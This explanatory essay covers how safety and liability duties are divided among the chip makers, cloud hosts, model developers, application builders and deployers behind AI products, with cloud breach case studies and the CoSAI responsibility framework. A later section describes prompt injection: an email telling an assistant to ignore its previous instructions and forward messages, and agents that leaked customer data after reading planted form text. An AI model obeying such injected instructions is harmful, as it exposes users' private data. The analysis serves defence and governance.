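# Who is responsible for safety across the layers of the AI deployment stack

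## The layers of an AI product and the kinds of responsibility for it

The AI stack is the layers of hardware, software and services that deliver an AI product. A different firm may run each layer, and each firm's choices affect the product's safety (whether it harms people through what it does) and its security (whether attackers can get into it). When a product hurts someone, the injured person, the regulators and the firms have to work out which firm should have prevented the harm and which should pay. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers who write about this use "responsible" in several senses, and a firm that is responsible in one sense may not be responsible in another.

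Many firms are involved. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and mapped a network of about 9,700 organisations. They call a firm upstream if it supplies something that materially enables another firm's AI work, and they call the firm that receives it downstream. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. The map is densest around the 36 large model developers where the search began, and it omits private deals, so it probably misses many of the small firms nearer the consumer.

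### From the chip to the patient

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The chatbot says it is, although taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The kinds of firms behind this chatbot are typical, and the mistake could have started at almost any layer of the product.

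The chip maker is at the bottom of the stack. It designs the processor that does the arithmetic and writes the driver, the software through which other programs use the chip. It controls how the memory guards against errors and how quickly flaws are fixed, and it may know about a defect before anyone else. But it doesn't know when one of its chips is being used to answer a question about warfarin, and if a number in the chip's memory were corrupted, the pharmacy would see only an odd answer.

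The cloud provider owns the machines and rents them out. It controls the buildings, the network and the barriers between customers, and it sees accounts, traffic and the condition of the hardware. It has no ready way to tell whether an AI product is giving good medical advice.

Those machines run an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, which is the software that loads a trained model and runs it to answer requests. The engine's developers control how it prepares text for the model and how it picks each next word, so a bug in their code can change the answers even if the model stays the same. They see the bug reports users send, but they may not know who has installed the engine if it is free to download. The model host chooses the engine and its settings, runs models on its own machines and sells access to them. It may be able to log the requests that pass through its machines, but it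 can learn little about who is asking or why from a line of text about a sore knee.

The model developer trained the model, chose the training data, and decided when the model should refuse or urge caution. It also knows how the model did in its own tests. If it sells the model as a service, it can see the questions users send. If it releases the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, it can no longer see how the model is used. In the pharmacy's case, a fine-tuner then trained the model further on transcripts of pharmacists talking to customers. The fine-tuner knows that extra data well but usually cannot inspect the original training data. It will find out what its own training has weakened only if it tests for it.

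The application builder turned all this into a product by adding written instructions, a database of drug leaflets and a chat window. It decided whether the chatbot asks about other medicines before it answers. It is the first firm with a whole product to test, though it cannot inspect most of the components. The pharmacy is the deployer, the organisation that offers the product to the public. It chose where the chatbot appears and whether a pharmacist reads the conversations. It has the prescription records and knows its customers, but it probably knows less about the model than any other firm in the stack. The patient controls only what to type and whether to follow the advice, and sees one answer under the pharmacy's name.

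*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same uneven spread of knowledge in general terms. Developers know their models' limits but not how others will use those models. The firms between the developer and the end user adapt the model for the setting in which harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. The organisation that uses the system understands that use best but may never hear of failures found upstream.

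### Four meanings of "responsible"

Saying that a firm was responsible for the warfarin answer can mean four things. The first is that the firm could have prevented it. The application builder, for example, could have tested the chatbot on a few hundred known dangerous drug pairs before launch. The second is that regulation gave the firm a duty, which a public authority may enforce even if nobody was hurt. Under European Union law, such duties depend on the firm's legal role. The third is that the firm had a duty under a contract, normally owed only to the other party. The fourth is that the firm is liable to the injured person, so a court can order it to pay compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must pay leaves out much that is useful. Industry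 responsibility charts assign safety tasks to firms, but they do not by themselves make anyone liable to a patient.

These four things are easily separated, partly because of contracts. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. The Taskforce is supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement, which is guidance on English law and does not bind the courts, treats the parties' contracts as the starting point for most disputes. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a model developer that tries to exclude liability for a customer's particular use of a system and to make the deployer responsible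 for testing. If the pharmacy signed terms like that, it took on a duty to test a system it is poorly placed to examine.

Regulation can produce a similar mismatch. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators usually hold the regulated firm responsible because they assume it can foresee and control the risks of its own activity. A firm that buys AI from suppliers may be unable to do so, because suppliers keep what they know confidential, because a supplier has not noticed the risk it created, or because the risk comes from interactions between several suppliers' parts and appears only in use. They propose keeping the regulated firm primarily responsible and adding duties for suppliers in proportion to what each contributes, knows and can prevent. That seems sensible, but it works only if someone can determine those proportions.

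The patient has no contract with the model developer or the fine-tuner, so the main route to a claim against them in English law is negligence, which covers harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a law firm's summary of the Taskforce's statement, lists what a claimant must show: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused foreseeable harm. Causation is likely to be the hardest of these to prove in a long supply chain. The claimant must usually show that the loss would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and a later event can break the causal link. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce thinks developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses a system, unless the system was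 obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse. It thinks they could be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable.

Under strict liability, a claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, and the maker is then liable even if it was careful. The patient would not have to find out which team made which mistake. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online legal journal, notes that the difficulty of finding this out has already prompted arguments for strict liability for algorithmic systems.

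Joint and several liability matters when more than one firm is found at fault. Suppose a court puts the patient's loss at $100,000 and assigns 80% of the fault to the application builder and 20% to the pharmacy. If the builder is bankrupt, the patient can collect the whole $100,000 from the pharmacy. IRMI's *Joint and several liability*, an insurance reference entry, notes that the rule applies in some US states and never allows double compensation. The Law Commission of Ontario stresses that the claimant must prove a case against a defendant before collecting anything from it, so the rule does not help a patient who cannot prove fault against anyone.

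### Many hands

Philosophers discussed that last difficulty well before AI products existed. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's conduct was a cause of the outcome and whether they acted of their own will.

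In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects the excuse that if one person had not contributed to an outcome, someone else would have. The excuse is often true in organisations, where people are replaceable, but accepting it for one person means accepting it for every possible replacement, which leaves nobody responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had there been no other sufficient act. Applied to firms, his reasoning would mean that a model developer could not defend itself by saying that the application builder could have bought a model from an equally careless rival.

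Thompson concedes that individual faults, even when all are counted, may not account for all the damage an organisation does. He proposes appointing independent, well-informed overseers in advance, who must watch for flaws in how the organisation works and take the blame if they leave them in place. This suits a single organisation better than a stack of separate firms, since nobody in the stack has the authority to appoint an overseer for the whole of it. A regulator or a very large customer might be able to appoint one.

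Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-authored, restates her analysis. Responsibility is spread within a company, where no one person makes every decision; between teams that write separate modules; between programs that depend on one another; and between software and hardware, when it is unclear which of them failed. Nissenbaum also described three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. Machine learning makes the problems of many hands and bugs worse. A pre-trained model is already the work of many people before anyone builds on it, and a developer can dismiss a harmful answer as part of a statistical system's expected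 error rate. Cooper and colleagues still think the technical challenge of tracing harms from reused models can be met.

### What a firm can see, and what its engineers look for

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, are less hopeful. They examine AI that one firm runs and others rent over a network. A firm in such a supply chain generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but may be unable to find out anything beyond that. They call this limit the accountability horizon. The pharmacy knows its application builder and may know whose model is inside. It probably does not know which inference engine the host runs, and the engine's developers will not know about the pharmacy.

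This matters most for risk assessment, on which much AI regulation relies. To judge the risk of bad drug advice, someone needs to know both how the developer made the model and who will use it to ask what kinds of questions. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no firm knows both. Faults also spread easily downstream. A bias in a shared AI service turns up in every application that depends on it, and a customer who notices something strange may struggle to work out which layer it came from.

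They also argue that some of this is deliberate. Large providers offer standard terms that disclaim liability for what happens through their services but let the providers change or withdraw those services at will. In data protection, providers tend to describe themselves as "processors" that only act on the customer's instructions, although the EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that the facts take precedence over the contract in determining a provider's role.

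Cobbe and colleagues base their argument on how cloud services and contracts work, and did not measure what particular firms know. The horizon is also further away for some firms than for others. Their paper describes a few providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that appear at several points in the same chain, and such a firm could presumably see much more than a pharmacy can. A provider could also extend its horizon by checking customers' identity and purpose, as banks do, which would give it some view of the next step or two. Tracking data as it passes between firms might reach further.

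More visibility would help only if people used it, and interviews with engineers give some reason to doubt that they would. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) held semi-structured interviews with 27 people who build AI systems. They recruited them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals. The participants, all but one of them men, were spread across four continents and included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors.

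Participants mostly acknowledged that AI could do harm but saw preventing it as someone else's job. A researcher who worked on a general method for improving models worried only about the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another upstream participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a buyer uses for gun barrels, and said he did not know how to stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer in the middle of the chain, who assembled translation demos from existing components, expected the next engineer to deal with bias and held the client who deploys the service ultimately responsible. Near the bottom of the chain, a technical lead who built virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

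Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that people can work on one part without understanding the inside of the others. Modularity is good engineering, but it also teaches people that whatever lies outside their own part is not their concern. There were exceptions in the study. One company cancelled a contract after its customer's unethical use of the software became widely known, and one team quietly let a project lapse after a member saw in the training video that it would track garment workers through fifteen-hour days. With 27 volunteers, the study cannot show how common the attitude is, and its interviews predate ChatGPT. The interviews also record what engineers believe about their role, not whether a particular harm followed. Still, participants at the top, middle and bottom of the chain gave the same answer, which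 is hard to explain by ignorance of the end use alone.

### Harm that arises between the layers

Modularity creates a further problem if the parts are less separate than engineers assume. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that let people in conventional supply chains isolate and correct a failure. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use "cascade" to describe how the effects of components build on one another. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The employee's passing complaint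 ends up as a formal report on file.

The warfarin answer could arise in the same way. Suppose the drug leaflet in the database carries the right warning, but in its last paragraph. The application builder has told the chatbot to keep its answers under sixty words, and the pharmacy has added an instruction not to alarm customers, so the chatbot leaves the warning out. Each part does what its owner intended and would pass a test on its own. The owners might not know of each other's instructions. According to *Position is Power* (2025), every organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt, the standing text that a model receives along with the user's question, but can see only the one it wrote.

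Neumann and Singh find that most audits test either the model by itself or the finished application from outside. An outside test could catch the missing warning without revealing why it went missing. They propose research but report no experiment, so it is still unclear how much real harm arises this way. An outside test may be enough for prevention, though. Someone who asked the finished chatbot about warfarin and ibuprofen before launch would have seen the problem without understanding the layers beneath.

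Any failure in the stack therefore raises three separate questions: who could have prevented the harm, who was obliged to prevent it, and who bears the loss? In the case of the pharmacy's chatbot, the application builder might well have been able to prevent the harm, because it had the finished product and the skill to test it. The pharmacy was probably obliged to, because it had signed an agreement making it responsible for testing. The patient might well bear the loss if no court finds that anyone was careless.

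## Cloud computing's division of duties and the Capital One breach

Cloud companies had to divide security duties with their customers well before anyone rented an AI model from them. They published charts, known as shared responsibility models, under which the provider secures the cloud itself and the customer secures whatever it puts there. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud in its *Shared Responsibility Model*. AI firms have since drawn up their own versions.

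The division of duties depends on what the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents a bare machine. The provider looks after the building, the hardware and the virtualisation layer, which is the software that splits one physical computer into several virtual ones. The customer patches the operating system, runs its own applications and configures the firewall. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the operating system, and the customer supplies its code and data. With software as a service (SaaS), such as web-based email, the provider runs the application too.

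| | Rented machine (IaaS) | Managed platform (PaaS) | Finished software (SaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware, virtualisation | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Application | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| User accounts, permissions, data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Some duties always stay with the customer. Even with Amazon's managed storage service, where Amazon runs all the underlying infrastructure, customers must choose their encryption options and decide who may read which files. This is sensible, since only the customer knows who should have access. But a firm that buys the most fully managed product can still lose its data through a careless permission or a stolen password.

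The chart is less clear about components that the provider builds and the customer's software relies on. One of these was central to the Capital One breach.

### How the data got out

On 22 and 23 March 2019 an outsider copied credit card applications that Capital One, a US bank, stored on AWS. The bank found out only in July, after an external security researcher reported a configuration weakness. Capital One estimates that the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the stolen data came from applications made between 2005 and early 2019, and included names, addresses, dates of birth and self-reported incomes. The thief also got about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. The FBI arrested a former Amazon engineer. According to the bank, the government believes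 it has recovered the data and has no evidence that anyone used it for fraud.

Krebs on Security (2019), a news site about computer crime, reconstructed the intruder's method from interviews with almost a dozen experts, one of whom knew details of the investigation. Capital One had misconfigured its web application firewall, a program that screens incoming web traffic. This let the intruder send the firewall a request and have it relay that request to a destination inside the bank's cloud system, a technique known as server-side request forgery (SSRF).

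The intruder used the firewall to reach Amazon's metadata service, which gives each rented machine information about itself, including temporary credentials for using other Amazon services. Only software on the machine can reach this service, and the firewall was running there. The credentials carried the permissions the bank had given the firewall's role. Those permissions were far too broad and let the intruder list and read the files in the bank's storage.

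Under Amazon's chart, the customer was clearly responsible for the firewall settings and the role's permissions. The metadata service was Amazon's software and was working as Amazon had designed it.

### Amazon and the senators

Amazon denied that its service was to blame. Stephen Schmidt, the chief security officer of AWS, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden on 13 August 2019 that SSRF "was not the primary factor". CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services* quotes the letter at length. Schmidt blamed the misconfigured firewall and permissions that were "likely broader than intended", and said an attacker with that access might have reached the data in several ways. He added that Amazon gave customers clear guidance on SSRF and sold a firewall that could block it. He said he knew of no other noteworthy case, although Banking Dive reports that he acknowledged there might be a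 small number that customers had not reported to Amazon.

Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren were not persuaded, and in October 2019 they asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate whether Amazon's failure to secure its service was an unfair business practice. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a statement from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, they argue that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness and so "shares some responsibility" for the theft. They pointed out in their letter that Google had included mandatory protection since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and that a researcher had publicly demonstrated the attack on Amazon's service in 2014. They attached an email as evidence that Amazon had known of the problem. An Amazon spokesperson called the letter "baseless and a publicity attempt from opportunistic politicians". The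 FTC confirmed receiving the letter and declined to comment further.

Amazon was right about the permissions. A firewall has no obvious need to read fourteen years of credit card applications, and Amazon could not have known which files the bank meant the firewall to reach. The claim that the intruder could have used another method is weaker. It resembles the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing anyway, which Dennis Thompson rejects in his work on the problem of many hands.

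A diligent customer probably would not have spotted the danger, either. Evan Johnson, who managed product security at Cloudflare, told Krebs on Security that SSRF was not something "that would show up on any critical configuration guide" for a customer without specialist knowledge of AWS. The firewall's standard detection rules also did not cover it. Johnson thought Amazon could fix the problem by requiring extra identifying information with each metadata request, as Google did, but acknowledged that this could break a lot of existing software.

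### Who paid

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. The OCC (2020) cited the bank's failure to assess the risks properly before moving major operations to the public cloud, and its slowness in correcting the problems. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) dates that failure to around 2015 and adds that the bank had inadequate network controls and handled security alerts poorly. Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and the board failed to hold managers accountable for some of the weaknesses the auditors did raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. The order makes no finding about Amazon.

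Customers filed more than 60 class actions against Capital One and Amazon. In September 2020 a federal judge in Virginia rejected most of the companies' arguments for dismissing the claims, including those against Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020). Amazon then asked for judgment without a trial, but the parties settled before the judge ruled on the request.

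The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia approved a $190 million fund for about 98 million people in its *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). That is less than two dollars each, before lawyers' fees. But few people had losses to claim, and the claimants' lawyers expected the fund to pay valid out-of-pocket claims in full or nearly in full, up to $25,000 a person. Everyone in the class could also get at least three years of identity protection services.

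Capital One agreed to pay the $190 million, and in return the class released both companies from further claims, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. Both companies "deny all liability" in the joint filing, which American Banker quotes. The fine and the settlement together cost the bank $270 million. No court decided whether Amazon owed the bank's customers anything. The bank's own duty of care was also unsettled. The judge referred that question to the Virginia Supreme Court, which declined to take it.

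### A fix that customers had to switch on

In November 2019, four months after the bank disclosed the breach, Amazon released a second version of its metadata service, in which software must first request a secret token and then present it each time to get credentials. Misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on the type of request used to get the token. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* says that this will keep such firewalls from reaching the service in "the vast majority of cases". It also argues that the token works better than requiring a fixed piece of identifying text, because many SSRF flaws let an attacker add that text. Amazon's analysis implies that this change to its service would probably have closed the route the intruder used.

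But Amazon left the old version running alongside the new one. It described the old version as "fully secure" and kept it for customers whose tools depended on it. Anyone who wanted the full protection had to turn the old version off.

Datadog's *State of AWS Security* found that 93% of Amazon machines were not enforcing the new version, and that 95% of organisations renting them had at least one vulnerable machine. Datadog Security Labs dates the 93% figure to September 2022, almost three years after the release. Datadog sells security monitoring and draws on data from its own customers, so its figures may not hold for everyone. A machine without the newer protection is not necessarily open to attack either, since an intruder still needs a flaw in the software running on it. Even so, 93% is too high a share to blame on a few careless customers.

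AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) announced that machines launched through the quick-start option on its website would use only the new version, as would new types of machine released from mid-2024. In March 2024, AWS (2024) added a setting that let customers make the new version the default for all new machines in an account.

By 2024, 32% of machines enforced the new version, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, which notes that Microsoft and Google already enforced similar protection by default. A year later the share was one in two, with older machines lagging behind, according to Tafani-Dereeper (2025) in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*. The change in defaults probably accounts for some of that growth, though Amazon was also urging customers to switch. Older machines may lag for some time yet, because enforcing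 the new version across an account doesn't affect machines already running with the old one enabled, according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*.

### The same problem at Snowflake

Companies use Snowflake's service to store and analyse large amounts of data. In 2024 thieves logged into its customers' accounts with stolen passwords. Malware had collected many of these passwords from infected computers, in some cases years earlier. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated and reported in June 2024 that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected. It found no evidence that the thieves had broken into Snowflake's own systems.

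The Snowflake accounts the thieves entered did not have multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Snowflake offered it, but customers were responsible for turning it on. Snowflake did not give administrators a setting to require it of all their users until July 2024, after the thefts. That October it made multi-factor login the default for people signing in with passwords to new accounts, and in December it announced that it would phase out password-only sign-in.

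### The argument from defaults

In both cases it was reasonable to give the customer the duty. A bank should configure its own firewall, and a company should control who logs into its accounts. But the provider decides, once for everyone, what happens when a customer does nothing. Even if 10,000 customers start with an unsafe setting and 95% of them change it, 500 are still exposed. The provider could have protected all 500 by shipping the safer setting.

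The same thing is happening with rented AI models. A program that uses one can identify itself to the cloud provider with a long-lived key, a kind of password that does not expire. Criminals steal these keys and resell access to the models. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that Microsoft's cloud creates such keys by default when a customer sets up its AI service, and that 97% of the organisations using the service keep that default. Only 17% of organisations using Amazon's AI model service, Bedrock, use the equivalent keys. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first counts organisations where the keys are available and the second counts those that use them. Still, it seems unlikely that all the Microsoft customers who kept the default did so deliberately.

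Amazon's main counterargument is that customers need freedom to configure their systems. AWS cites flexibility and customer control as benefits of its division of duties, and some customers do need them. One company may depend on old software that works only with the old metadata service, and another may want its files to be public because it is hosting a website.

But a safer default leaves most of this freedom intact. Customers can still turn the old metadata service back on for Amazon's newer machine types, without restarting the machine. According to Tafani-Dereeper, Amazon has blocked public access to new storage by default since April 2023, and customers can still publish files if they have a reason to. The case for freedom is much stronger for machines already running, since an unrequested change could take a working service offline. It is a weaker reason for leaving the old version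 enabled on new machines for more than four years after the fix came out.

A better objection to relying on defaults is that some settings have no single safe value that suits everyone. Amazon's permission system already has a safe default, because a new role can do nothing until the customer grants it permissions. Capital One granted too many, and although Amazon could have warned the bank, it could not have chosen the right permissions for it. Defaults work best for settings like multi-factor login, which almost every customer should have.

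Google Cloud responds to these difficulties with an approach it calls "shared fate", in which it stays involved in the customer's security beyond its own assigned duties. It offers safer default settings, ready-made configurations that customers can copy, and a programme for buying cyber insurance from outside insurers. This should help customers that do not know which settings matter. It does not make Google liable for customers' losses, since the insurers carry that risk.

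It is hard to tell how much difference shared fate has made. Google protected its metadata service by default years before Amazon, but its customers do no better with long-lived keys. Datadog found that the share of Google Cloud service accounts (the identities that programs use) with keys more than three years old rose from about 17% in 2023 to 29% in 2026, compared with 30% for Amazon users. The keys counted in 2026 were created in 2023 or earlier, so a safer default introduced today would take years to affect these figures.

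## Responsibility charts for AI: the Coalition for Secure AI framework

Microsoft applied the cloud's division of responsibility between provider and customer to AI products, which it divides into three layers. The platform layer is the model and everything needed to run it, including filters that block harmful requests and answers. The application layer is the product itself and any plugins and databases it uses. This layer needs its own safety system to inspect the material that the application adds to a user's question. The usage layer covers who may log in, what staff may use the product for, and whether they have been trained to recognise a faked voice or video.

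As with cloud services, the customer's duties depend on what it buys. A company that subscribes to a finished assistant, such as Microsoft's Copilot, is mainly responsible for the usage layer, while one that rents a model and builds its own application must also secure the application. Microsoft recommends starting with the finished assistant because it requires the least expertise. This is probably good advice for most companies, though Microsoft has a financial interest in giving it because it sells the assistant.

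Microsoft's chart lists only two parties, the customer and an "AI provider". That works well enough when Microsoft supplies everything. But the "AI provider" behind the pharmacy's chatbot would be a model developer, a fine-tuner, a model host and a cloud company, and each could argue that a duty belonged to one of the others.

### Five layers, eight roles and one accountable party

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, set out to name the responsible party in each case. Its governing board approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (CoSAI, 2026) on 26 May. The framework lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among its contributors.

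The framework has five layers. The business and usage layer, at the top, covers the regulations an organisation must follow and the policies it sets for its staff. The information layer covers data, including what an AI system may look up. The application layer is the product, and the platform layer is the services that host and run models. The model provider layer, at the bottom, covers how the developer trained, tested and documented the model. CoSAI added the information and model provider layers to the three that Microsoft uses.

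CoSAI also defines eight roles. It calls the model developer the "model provider" and the application builder the "application developer". It has separate roles for platform providers, data providers, the people who use a product, and the staff who govern an organisation's use of AI. Another covers suppliers of agent platforms, software that other firms build agents on (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools).

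The eighth role is model serving, which is roughly what a model host does. CoSAI separates it from training the model and from running the physical machines, which is an improvement on treating everything below the application as one platform. Whoever serves a model should check it for tampering before loading it, isolate it while it runs, and monitor its output.

CoSAI's main rule is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". The accountable party answers for the outcome. Another party may be "responsible", which means that it does the work, and others may "support" it. Four rows from CoSAI's tables show how this works:

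| Activity | Model developer | Cloud or platform provider | Agent platform supplier | Application builder | User or deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filtering and moderation | Accountable | Support | Support | Support | Responsible |
| Application safety systems | Support | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Fine-tuning and customisation | Accountable | Support | Support | Responsible | Support |
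| Computing infrastructure | Support | Accountable | Support | Support | Not involved |

CoSAI's four tables of this kind contain 17 rows, each with exactly one accountable party. The deployer or its users are accountable for seven activities, mostly involving policies, training and monitoring staff. The cloud or platform provider is accountable only for computing infrastructure, and the agent platform supplier is accountable for nothing. The tables have no column for model serving, so a model host presumably has to use the one for platform providers.

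The content filtering row is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework. CoSAI includes checking inputs and filtering outputs in the application builder's role, but this row lists the builder only as supporting. The model developer is accountable, although it may be unable to tell whether the builder installed a filter.

It is also unclear how far the framework applies to an accident like the warfarin answer. The application safety row would make the application builder accountable, but CoSAI's statement of scope limits the project to security and leaves out safety, hallucinations and harmful content. A pharmacy could still use the tables to plan for such accidents, though CoSAI designed them mainly to address attacks.

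### A prompt injection divided four ways

The framework's worked example is a prompt injection attack, in which an attacker places hostile instructions in text that a model reads. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an email telling an AI assistant to ignore its previous instructions and forward the user's last ten messages to the attacker. A vulnerable model might obey, because its real instructions also reach it as text.

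In CoSAI's example, an attacker uses a prompt injection to get past the safeguards of a customer-facing chatbot, which then reveals personal data from a connected database. The model developer is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for isolating customers' systems from one another, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application builder is responsible for the chatbot's safeguards, for checking what users type, and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The deployer is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may see, and having a plan for when something goes wrong.

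CoSAI hopes the parties will then stop arguing about fault and work out which controls failed and who has to repair each one. The duties of the application builder and the deployer are specific enough for this. If the pharmacy had connected its chatbot to a drug database but not to prescription records, no prompt injection could have made the chatbot reveal a prescription.

The model developer's duty is much vaguer. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections, monitors live traffic and hires outside testers to attack its systems, but acknowledges that these measures together don't guarantee protection. It also says there is no rigorous standard way to compare how well agents resist these attacks. Without one, it is hard to say how susceptible a model must be before its developer has failed in its duty. A developer can fulfil the documentation part of that duty by publishing a warning,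 but this doesn't make the model safer.

Anthropic concludes that security depends on choices made by every party. Model developers stand to benefit from that conclusion, but it seems right in this case. Better training would make the attack less likely to succeed, and tighter access would limit what the attacker could get if it did.

Researchers found similar flaws in two commercial products in 2026. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that they put instructions in a public contact form for prospective customers of a company using Salesforce's Agentforce. The agent treated the instructions as trusted and emailed out data about other prospective customers. Text entered in a SharePoint form could also make Microsoft's Copilot send customer data to an attacker's email address. Both companies patched the flaws. The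 OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI Agents* (2026) credits the discoveries to Capsule Security.

Patching a flaw does not settle who was responsible for it. According to *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire*, a blog post by the security vendor PointGuard AI, Salesforce disputed findings against its product by calling them configuration-specific and stressed the value of human oversight. Both sides of such a dispute could cite CoSAI's framework. For finished software, it makes the customer responsible for configuring the application and the provider responsible for its design and safety systems. A separate table on prompts makes the customer responsible for user input however it buys the product, apparently even if the user is a stranger filling in a public form. The customer could reply that an agent that follows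 instructions submitted through a public form is badly designed, and that design is the provider's responsibility.

### Exceptions to the rule

Another table in the framework compares four ways of buying AI: finished software, a managed platform, an agent platform and rented machines. For each option, it describes the customer's and the provider's responsibilities at each of the five layers. Of the 20 customer entries, 11 are "Shared".

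This need not break the rule of one accountable party, because each layer contains many activities. In *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), security consultant Robert Chuvala considers a company that runs its application on Cloudflare's servers and sends questions to a model that Anthropic hosts. The platform layer then has two accountable parties, so Chuvala divides it further. Cloudflare is accountable for keeping the application online, and Anthropic for keeping the model available.

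That works for outages, but somebody has to make the division and get the suppliers to accept it before anything goes wrong. The approach is also harder to apply to a single item. CoSAI's table on prompts lists responsibility for retrieved documents as "Shared" on a managed platform. An attacker can hide instructions in one of those documents, and the table doesn't show how to divide responsibility for it.

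The column for rented machines has a more basic problem, which is that CoSAI labels all five layers both "customer-owned", which it defines as the customer being fully accountable, and "provider-managed", which it defines as the provider owning and operating them. This is probably a drafting error. The appendix is clearer about the platform layer, where it follows the usual cloud split and makes the customer responsible for the software that serves the model.

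CoSAI departs from its rule more deliberately for agents. It grades their autonomy from level 0, where a system only provides information, to level 5, where an agent makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, the user or the deployer is accountable for what the agent does. At levels 2 and 3, where a person approves the agent's plan or supervises its work, the application builder is accountable. At levels 4 and 5, the agent platform supplier and the application builder share accountability, while the deployer remains accountable for setting the agent's limits.

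So the rule of one accountable party does not hold for the systems that people supervise least. CoSAI seems aware of this problem, since it advises organisations using level 5 agents to get accountability clauses from the agent platform supplier. But according to Chuvala, Anthropic's customer contracts do not specify how much autonomy an agent may have, and customers have to set the limits themselves.

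Chuvala's article also misreads CoSAI's scheme for human intervention, which suggests that the scheme is easy to get wrong. In the framework, the five tiers become more forceful, from soft guidance at the first to an emergency shutdown at the fifth. Chuvala describes them in nearly the reverse order, from required approval before an action to a review of the records. If a supplier or a customer made the same mistake in a contract, the two could agree on "tier 5" when one meant an emergency shutdown and the other meant a review of the records.

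Under the framework, the model developer is accountable for fine-tuning even when the application builder does it. That is reasonable if the builder uses the developer's own paid fine-tuning service, where the developer can inspect the training data and refuse it. It makes much less sense for downloaded weights, because the developer cannot see what others do with them.

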